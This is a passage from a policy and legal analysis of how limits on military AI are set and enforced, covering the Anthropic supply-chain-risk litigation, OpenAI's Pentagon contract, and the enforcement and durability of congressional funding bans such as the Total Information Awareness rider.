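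The contract may also undercut the controls. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the department may use the model for all lawful purposes, and the published text does not settle which term takes precedence if a classifier blocks a lawful request. Washington Technology calls the arrangement ironic because the Pentagon had objected to a private company constraining the military, then appeared to give OpenAI considerable control over how its model works in practice. Trump's June memorandum makes that control harder to maintain. If the Pentagon adds a clause saying no company may "prevent use of" an AI system, OpenAI could hardly keep a filter that blocks lawful searches.

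Altman seems to regard the safety stack as something the government puts up with. According to Tillipman, he told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If he is right, the controls would last only as long as the Pentagon found OpenAI's models hard to replace.

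The supplier's technical controls might not be available at all for the Army's target-recognition tool. Soldiers need the tool when jamming has cut their connection, so the model would have to run on a laptop or on the drone. Once the Army holds a copy on its own hardware, the supplier can no longer see the requests or update the filters, and can limit use only through the contract.

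## The Anthropic dispute and the question of who sets the limits

Contract terms were almost Anthropic's only means of limiting how the US military used its AI model Claude. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed Claude on a military network, Anthropic could not see users' requests, change the model or switch it off. In February 2026 the company refused to drop two of its terms, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that shuts a supplier out of defense work. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

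### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military users was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

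In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the weapons work and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address some of the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

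Two incidents made officials more suspicious. Michael later stated that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

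Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who in January had ordered "any lawful use" terms into all AI contracts, met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

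Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

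Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed 10 U.S.C. 3252 as part of the fiscal 2011 NDAA, because it worried that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. It passed 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 for federal agencies in general. Under both, the official must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The laws differ in other ways:

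| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Main safeguard in dispute | The secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered | The supplier must get notice and a chance to respond, though an urgent need can delay both |
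| What the agency can exclude | The supplier's products in national security systems, including those sold through other contractors | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court that reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026 |

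If the defense firm had built the Army's target-recognition tool on Claude, either law would let the Pentagon exclude the tool. If the firm sold the Army payroll software with Claude inside, section 3252 would probably not apply, because payroll is not a national security system, but section 4713 could. Neither law would stop the firm from using Claude to write software for a supermarket.

Read literally, Hegseth's post barred a defense contractor even from renting Anthropic an office. This went further than Part B of the Huawei ban, which Congress had enacted. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. Section 3252 also gives the defense secretary no power over what other agencies buy, so Trump's order to the whole government needed some other legal basis.

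### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violates the First Amendment. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only risk analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused the term quietly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for two years without any official recording a supply-chain concern.

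The judge also ruled that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because she read it as covering hidden sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to installed models, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and many other software suppliers could also try to corrupt their updates.

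The process was also poor. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one a business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits, and officials can still end the relationship by lawful means. She also rejected the claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers, though she found that agencies had violated Anthropic's rights by carrying it out.

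### The appeals court's split decision

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

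On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the words "any person" and "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The majority considered this manipulation that denies the user a function, even if the company's intentions are good. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

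The majority accepted that milder measures were unavailable, because the Pentagon would have had to examine every use of Claude by each of its main contractors. It excused the lack of advance notice, since Anthropic had responded afterwards and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also rejected the free speech claim, because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI policy.

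Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that the word covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Bot Mutiny quotes her. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

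The majority's reading of section 4713 has hardly any limit, although the majority is right that the section is broader than section 3252, and it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that older law. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the May hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, yet in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of that kind. OpenAI would seem more exposed than Anthropic, because it runs filters on the Pentagon's requests. Claude's refusals are also weaker evidence than they sound. The one the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with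 the agency to fix it.

The two courts disagree on the speech question. Both had Michael's memo, but Lin saw retaliation and the majority saw a failed negotiation. The memo supports both readings because it contains complaints about both Anthropic's terms and its press statements.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians are among those who filed briefs in support, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's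 statements point to a different kind of threat.

The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The section 4713 designation stays in force until the court acts.

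### The Pentagon's case for control

The courts have ruled on what two statutes allow, which does not settle who ought to set the limits. The Pentagon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters choose the president, who commands the military, and nobody elects the executives of an AI company.
2. The law already limits what the military may do, so choosing among lawful uses is the government's job.
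3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses can hold up an operation in which lives are at stake.
4. The military therefore cannot rely on such a supplier.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this account, the dispute was about who decides the limits, and the Pentagon would have objected to any limit that a supplier could interpret for itself.

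The second premise is the most doubtful. The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, so "any lawful use" lets the department set some of its own limits. A defender can reply that Congress can step in whenever it likes and that voters can remove a president, while neither controls a company's usage policy. This reply is good for uses the public knows about but much weaker for a classified surveillance program.

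The third premise is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could not switch Claude off and the Pentagon had known about both limits for two years. Vague terms can still cause problems. An officer urgently trying to find a hostage should not have to wonder whether searching phone records counts as "mass surveillance", or call Anthropic to ask. That is a reason to write clearer terms or buy from another company, but it doesn't justify barring Anthropic from unrelated work for other contractors.

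### Anthropic's case for refusing

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed more narrowly that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for a job it cannot do safely. The buyer loses nothing it was entitled to, because it can go to a competitor.

This argument is persuasive for weapons. A developer that has seen its model make mistakes is well placed to say that the model should not choose whom to kill, just as a crane maker can rate its crane for ten tons without taking over the building site. By this reasoning, the limit should loosen as the model improves, and Anthropic did describe the problem as one of current ability.

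The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance. Claude might well be very good at tracking millions of Americans, and that is most of the worry. Amodei did mention the risk of collecting more than the user intended, which is a reliability concern. But his main reason was that the law has fallen behind the technology and that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values. Many people would agree with him, but this is a political judgment by the head of a company, who could reverse it next year without anyone else's approval.

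Anthropic's best reply is that people and companies refuse work on moral grounds all the time, and that refusing to help with something is different from forbidding it. This reply depends on the government having other suppliers, and Hegseth said he had many. If only one company could supply a model good enough for the job, its refusal would come much closer to the veto the Pentagon fears.

### The case for Congress

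Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, would leave decisions about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons to Congress and the courts. A statute would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary, and members of Congress would have to defend it in public. It would also answer the Pentagon's first premise, since Congress is elected too.

If the limits are left to Congress, it might not act. None of the Senate bills that followed the dispute had become law by October. Until Congress acts, the executive branch will set the limits alone if suppliers are not allowed to set them.

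People who think Congress should set the limits can accept this and treat contract limits as a stopgap. The most sensible division of labor seems to be for suppliers to decide what their products can do reliably and for Congress to decide what the government may do to its citizens, with a supplier's limit on surveillance applying until Congress has voted. Congress could protect these limits by adding one sentence to section 4713 stating that a restriction disclosed in a contract is not by itself a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to sign the contract, but it could no longer use that law to punish the company for offering those terms.

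### What Anthropic's limits stopped

Lin's account describes no strike or surveillance program that either limit prevented. The limits may have prevented some, because an officer who dropped an idea after reading the policy would leave no record, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. The clearest effect is that Anthropic did not agree to supply Claude for the two uses. It could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another model, and OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" within hours of the designation, with limits of its own.

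The government also kept using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's order required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, after Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos, the White House discussed working with the company on it. The Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic's products a security risk the month before. In early September, Michael said the company was still classified as a security risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

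The designation had a larger effect on other companies than the limits had on the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures took full effect, they would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

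Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names, and so did four industry associations, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, one of the four, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

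Contractors still have to protect their own business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than section 4713 requires. An AI company that wants a similar limit on government use now risks losing contractors as customers too, and may well decide not to ask for one.

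## Who can enforce a funding prohibition

Anthropic's limits depended on a contract that the Pentagon could refuse to sign. Congress can impose a funding prohibition without the Pentagon's agreement, but enforcing it takes three steps. Someone must detect that an agency spent money on the forbidden purpose, someone with authority must declare the spending unlawful, and someone must stop it or punish the officials responsible. GAO does the second step fairly well, but detection has often depended on luck, and courts and prosecutors rarely stop the spending or punish officials.

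### Detecting a breach: Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Its best-known program was Total Information Awareness (TIA), later renamed Terrorism Information Awareness. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists planning an attack have to rent cars, apply for visas and buy plane tickets, and that software could find the pattern in millions of such records. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the software would look for suspicious patterns and then identify the people behind them. It would therefore have to search the records of a great many innocent people.

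Congress ended the program in section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004. The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), forbids officials to obligate any money "appropriated or otherwise made available in this or any other Act" for TIA. It defines the program as TIA under either name "or any successor program", whichever part of the government funds it, and includes the individual components DARPA had developed. On its face, this wording stops an agency from saving the program by renaming it or moving it elsewhere.

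The same sentence exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described in a classified annex and paid for through the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. People without a security clearance could not tell how much of TIA the exemption preserved.

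It seems to have preserved a lot. Within five months, Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, reported that the survivors included some of TIA's 18 projects on finding links between people and events in large databases, among its most contentious research. Congressional officials would not say which projects had moved. Two years later, the National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced two larger pieces to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA):

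- The prototype system that tied TIA's tools together became "Basketball". A consulting firm, Hicks & Associates, had won a $19 million contract to build it in 2002.
- Genoa II, software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". A contract for it worth $3.7 million followed in October 2005.

A Pentagon document described Basketball in exactly the words of the original TIA contract. A Hicks employee reminded colleagues by email that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

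It is hard to say whether any of this broke the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* reads section 8131 as allowing unspecified parts of TIA to continue in the classified budget. If the classified annex described Basketball and Topsail, officials did what Congress had quietly agreed to, and only the public was misinformed. If it did not, both look like successor programs or components covered by the ban. The National Journal's documents did not show whether anyone had used the tools on Americans.

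Even Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA and sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could not get a public answer about whether intelligence agencies had taken over Poindexter's projects. When he asked at a hearing in February 2006, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. The most detailed public evidence came from a reporter who had obtained a contractor's emails.

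The National Research Council concluded that the ban had mainly driven data mining out of public view and ended research on protecting privacy. That research included a "privacy appliance" that would have sat between analysts and the databases and hidden people's identities from anyone not authorized to see them. The criticism about privacy research is strong, but the one about secrecy is weaker because the NSA's research office had already awarded $64 million in contracts for similar work in September 2002, a year before the ban.

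The same thing could happen to the Army's target-recognition tool. If Congress banned it but exempted certain tools "described in a classified annex", the Army could cancel the contract and a secret program could hire the same firm under a new name. To discover this, an auditor would need a clearance, access to the annex and some reason to compare the two contracts. Congress could make this evasion harder by publishing the exceptions and requiring the Pentagon to tell the committees where each part of a cancelled program went.

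### Declaring it unlawful: two GAO decisions

GAO issues legal opinions on spending when committees, members of Congress or agencies ask for them. It gets the facts and legal arguments from the agency concerned, then publishes its conclusion. It cannot order an agency to do anything.

In April 2011 Congress adopted a rider by Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of science budgets. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Three weeks later the office's director, John Holdren, began several days of meetings with Chinese officials in Washington on patents, procurement and climate science. He also gave a dinner in their honor. The office put the cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees. In *Office of Science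 and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011) told a House subcommittee that, in GAO's opinion, the office had violated the rider and, as a result, the Antideficiency Act.

The office admitted the meetings but argued that the rider could not constitutionally apply to them. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) agreed, reasoning that the president alone conducts diplomacy and chooses who does it, so agencies may disregard a funding ban that interferes with this power. It accepts the ban for other activities. Congress could, for example, refuse to pay for the office to attend a conference of American businesses on meeting energy targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China. GAO declined to judge the constitutional question, which it leaves to the courts, and applied the law as written.

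Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", SpaceNews reported. The request had little chance because the department had already approved the meetings. Congress had more success cutting the office's budget. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* described a House committee bill that would have reduced the budget from $6.6 million to $3 million, and the final act provided $4.5 million. Congress also softened the ban. From the next fiscal year, the office could meet Chinese officials if it certified to the appropriations committees two weeks ahead that the meeting posed no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

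The second decision, GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014), concerned a much larger sum, $988,400. On May 31, 2014, the Pentagon sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American sergeant. A rider in that year's defense appropriations act barred the Pentagon from using the act's money for such transfers unless it followed a section of the NDAA that required it to notify congressional committees 30 days in advance. The Pentagon's letters to the committees were dated the day of the transfer. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had spent the money, which came from an Army operating account, unlawfully.

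The Pentagon replied that the transfer was lawful once the defense secretary had made the findings that the NDAA required, with or without notice. GAO answered that this reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon also argued that waiting 30 days would have interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives, but GAO again did not rule on the constitutional argument. The Week reported that, according to the Pentagon, the Justice Department had approved the exchange.

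A GAO spokesman told UPI (2014) that the decision was a legal finding and that GAO would take no further action. In September 2014 the House voted 249 to 163 to condemn the detainee exchange. By then the detainees had been in Qatar for three months, and a legal finding could not undo the transfer, just as it could not undo a military strike.

Both cases were easy for GAO to decide because the events were public, the agencies supplied the sums involved, and it was simple to check whether a meeting was with China or a letter arrived 30 days early. GAO would have no such clear test for a ban that relied on "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon would probably have classified the facts.

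### The Antideficiency Act and its unused penalty

When a law bans spending for a purpose, GAO treats the amount available for that purpose as zero, so even a $3,500 expense violates the Antideficiency Act. The agency must then report the violation, and the officials responsible can lose their jobs or, if they broke the law knowingly and willfully, go to prison.

No federal employee appears ever to have been prosecuted or convicted under the Act, according to GAO, as cited by the American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute. One reason may be that only the Justice Department can bring charges, and it had sided with the agency in both the Bergdahl and China cases. An official who relied on the department's advice would have a very good defense against a charge of willfully breaking the law, even under a later administration.

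The threat may still have some effect. The American Action Forum argues that the mere possibility of a felony charge improves compliance, and quotes an Internal Revenue Service employee who testified that because of the criminal penalties, "we take it very seriously". Agencies also report their own violations. GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* counts five violations of statutory spending restrictions that agencies reported for fiscal 2023. The agency acknowledged the breach in writing in each case, but the count excludes any breaches that nobody noticed or reported.

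### Who can sue

If neither the agency nor the Justice Department acts, someone would have to sue to have a court stop the spending. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal right to bring that type of claim. Funding bans rarely mention either requirement.

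In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), criminal defendants successfully invoked a rider because the government was prosecuting them. Since December 2014, Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent certain states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. Federal prosecutors in California and Washington kept charging growers and sellers, and argued that the rider protected states, not individuals. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and ruled that prosecuting people for conduct that a state's medical marijuana law allows prevents the state from implementing that law. The defendants had standing because they faced prison as a result of the forbidden spending. The court sent the cases back to give the defendants a chance to show that they had strictly complied with state law.

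The protection was incomplete because marijuana remained illegal under federal law. The court warned that if Congress dropped the rider, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done while it was in force.

Opponents of President Trump's border wall were in a much weaker position because they had to bring the lawsuit themselves. In early 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for border fencing, far less than Trump had asked for. The Pentagon then moved $2.5 billion of its funds to fence construction. Its appropriations act allowed transfers only for unforeseen needs and not for an item Congress had denied. The fiscal 2027 House bill contains the same limits. The Sierra Club, an environmental group whose members used the land, sued and won an order stopping the work.

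In July 2019 the Supreme Court lifted that order in a single paragraph, finding that the government had sufficiently shown, at that early stage, that the plaintiffs had no cause of action to challenge the transfers. The Ninth Circuit ruled the following June that the transfers were illegal, but construction continued until President Biden halted it in January 2021. The Supreme Court never resolved the dispute. GAO, Congress's auditor, had meanwhile concluded that the transfers were lawful, so it would not have helped the plaintiffs.

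The House of Representatives sued separately. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that the House had standing to claim that the executive branch had spent money without an appropriation. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2021, after a change of president made the dispute moot. The courts have therefore not settled whether a chamber of Congress can sue over a violated funding ban.

The 2025 foreign-aid cases were about money the president refused to spend, but they also show who can enforce Congress's decisions. That August, Trump cancelled $4.9 billion in foreign aid through a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel funds that reaches Congress so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to act. Aid groups sued. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money while the case continued. It said the government had made a sufficient showing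 that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which regulates delays in spending, barred the groups' suit. The court also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs.

Trump used the same method on domestic programs in September 2026. GAO declared the move illegal four days after the announcement and one day before the fiscal year ended (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). The 1974 act lets the head of GAO sue to release withheld money, but GAO has filed only one such suit, in 1975, and the government released the funds before the court ruled. GAO has no similar power to enforce funding bans. If the Army spent money on a forbidden weapon, GAO could publish an opinion but could not sue.

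### A lawsuit over a forbidden AI system

Suppose a rider bars the Army from spending money to fire on targets that its target-recognition tool has picked and no soldier has confirmed, and the Army does it anyway. Several people might want to sue:

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A taxpayer | Misspent taxes | Courts almost never accept this as a personal injury |
| A member of Congress | The Army ignored the member's vote | Individual members can rarely sue over Congress's powers |
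| The family of someone killed abroad | A death | Courts usually refuse to review military targeting |
| A soldier told to use the tool | An order to break the law | The soldier may have to disobey first |
| A rival supplier | A lost sale | The suit could challenge a purchase but not a strike |
| A defendant whom the tool helped to identify | Possible imprisonment | The defendant has to find out about the tool |

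The family has by far the worst injury but perhaps the least chance of winning in court. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, holding that the decision to strike was a political question that courts could not review. This family could argue that a rider gives judges a legal rule to apply, so they would not have to second-guess a commander. That is a better argument than the Yemeni family had, but a court could still dismiss the case by finding that the rider gives the family no cause of action.

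The soldier's prospects are not much better. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a case by an Army captain who considered the war against the Islamic State illegal because Congress had not authorized it. The judge found that the captain lacked standing and that the case raised a political question. A soldier court-martialed for refusing to use the tool would at least be a defendant, as the marijuana growers were, and could argue that the order was unlawful, but few soldiers would take that risk to test a spending law.

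A ban on domestic surveillance would be easier to enforce in court than a ban on a weapon used abroad, because surveillance sometimes leads to a trial. If a rider barred the use of AI to track Americans and prosecutors relied on the results, the defendant could make an argument like the one in *McIntosh*. People who only suspect that the government is watching them would probably fail if they sued. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or would soon intercept, their communications.

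Congress could help by creating a cause of action and specifying who may sue, as San Francisco did in its surveillance ordinance, but plaintiffs would still need the concrete injury that the Constitution requires. For a military use ban, the most practical plaintiff may be a supplier that lost a contract to a forbidden system, because its injury is financial and it has the money to sue.

### Signing statements and the commander in chief

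When presidents sign a bill, they often issue a signing statement that identifies funding bans they may not follow. The statement does not change the law, but it shows officials how the president wants them to interpret it.

The White House's *Statement by the President* (2003) on the act that ended TIA did not object to the ban itself. It called the act's references to the classified annex "advisory" because the annex was not part of the law. Objecting to secret law is reasonable, but it meant the White House did not consider itself bound by the annex's description of which TIA tools could continue. President Bush also reserved the right, as commander in chief, to start highly secret programs without the advance notice to Congress that the act required. If a president did this for a forbidden AI system, the committees could not detect a breach because they would not know the program existed.

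When President Obama signed the fiscal 2014 NDAA in December 2013, he warned that its rules on moving Guantánamo detainees would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances". The Bergdahl exchange took place five months later.

Congress uses funding bans partly because it has clear control over money. But the Justice Department argued in its opinion on the China rider that, although Congress may refuse to fund something, it may not use money to control a presidential power that it could not control directly. Defenders of Congress answer that the Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation and lets Congress raise armies and make rules for them, so limits on weapons fall within Congress's own powers.

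The strength of the president's argument against an AI ban depends on what the ban forbids. A ban on buying the target-recognition tool hardly affects command in battle. Congress decides every year which weapons to buy, and a president who could ignore its refusals would not need appropriations at all. A ban on using a tool the Army already has comes closer to directing an operation. The president's argument would be strongest if a unit were attacked by more drones than its soldiers could shoot down by hand, and a rider forbade them to switch on an autonomous defense they already had. Congress could prevent that conflict by exempting the defense of troops against incoming fire, as several of the autonomous weapons bills do.

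Few plaintiffs can sue, so courts seldom settle these disputes. In practice, the executive branch's interpretation governs the operation, and Congress can respond only afterwards.

### Bans that officials obey without a court

Still, a funding ban can restrain a president even when no court enforces it. The strongest evidence comes from Guantánamo, the prison also involved in the Bergdahl case. Obama promised in 2009 to close it, but from 2011 Congress barred the use of money to bring its detainees into the United States. Obama repeatedly objected to the restrictions, including on constitutional grounds, but he never moved a detainee into the country in defiance of them, although no court had ordered him to comply. When he left office, 41 men were still held there. He had broken the notice rule for one quick exchange when a soldier's life was at stake, but he obeyed this ban even though it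 blocked one of his main promises.

President Nixon also complied with a wartime ban. In 1973 Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina after August 15, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. When the United States used force to rescue Americans from the region in 1975, GAO accepted that a rescue was not the "combat activity" Congress had banned.

Officials sometimes do more than the law requires. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese citizens from a conference on planets outside the solar system, citing Wolf's rider. Wolf pointed out that the rider covered only bilateral dealings with China and its companies, and NASA reversed the decision. The TIA ban also had effects, despite the exception. DARPA closed Poindexter's office, and the head of one research company told Sniffen that the shutdown had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget. The Transportation Security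 Administration ran the missing tests of Secure Flight under a condition, although the president had called earlier versions of it advisory.

This is partly because spending takes many people. A budget officer has to release the money and a contracting officer has to sign, and neither wants to explain a violation to the appropriations committees that will decide the agency's next budget. Bringing a detainee to an American prison would have taken months and dozens of such approvals.

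These examples are all public, so they exclude any breach that nobody discovered. They also involve acts that are hard to hide, such as bombing a country or holding a conference. A soldier can fire on an unconfirmed target picked by software the Army already owns without a new contract or a budget officer's signature. The habits that make officials obey funding bans would therefore probably work much better for a ban on buying such software than for a ban on using it.

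## How long funding bans and procurement rules last

In this section, durability means how long a limit binds officials, which can be much shorter than the time it stays on the books. The U.S. Code, for example, still contains a ban on underground nuclear tests that, by its own terms, ended in 1998.

Limits can end in four ways. Suppose Congress bars the Army from paying for strikes on targets that no soldier has confirmed. The ban can expire with the fiscal year, Congress can repeal it, or an official can waive it for one war or one unit. The technology can also change so that the ban no longer covers it, for example if the Army switches to software that the drafters did not describe.

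Expiry and repeal differ mainly in which side has to win a vote. Supporters of a yearly rider need a new majority every year to keep it, while opponents of a ban with no end date need a majority, and usually the president's signature, to repeal it. Four older limits on weapons show how this works over time, though other causes also played a part in each case.

### Anti-satellite tests

In the early 1980s the Air Force was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. At first, Congress allowed tests against objects in space if the president certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. President Reagan sent the certification on August 20, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). On September 13 the missile destroyed an aging research satellite. That was still its only test against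 an object in space when the Los Angeles Times published *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*.

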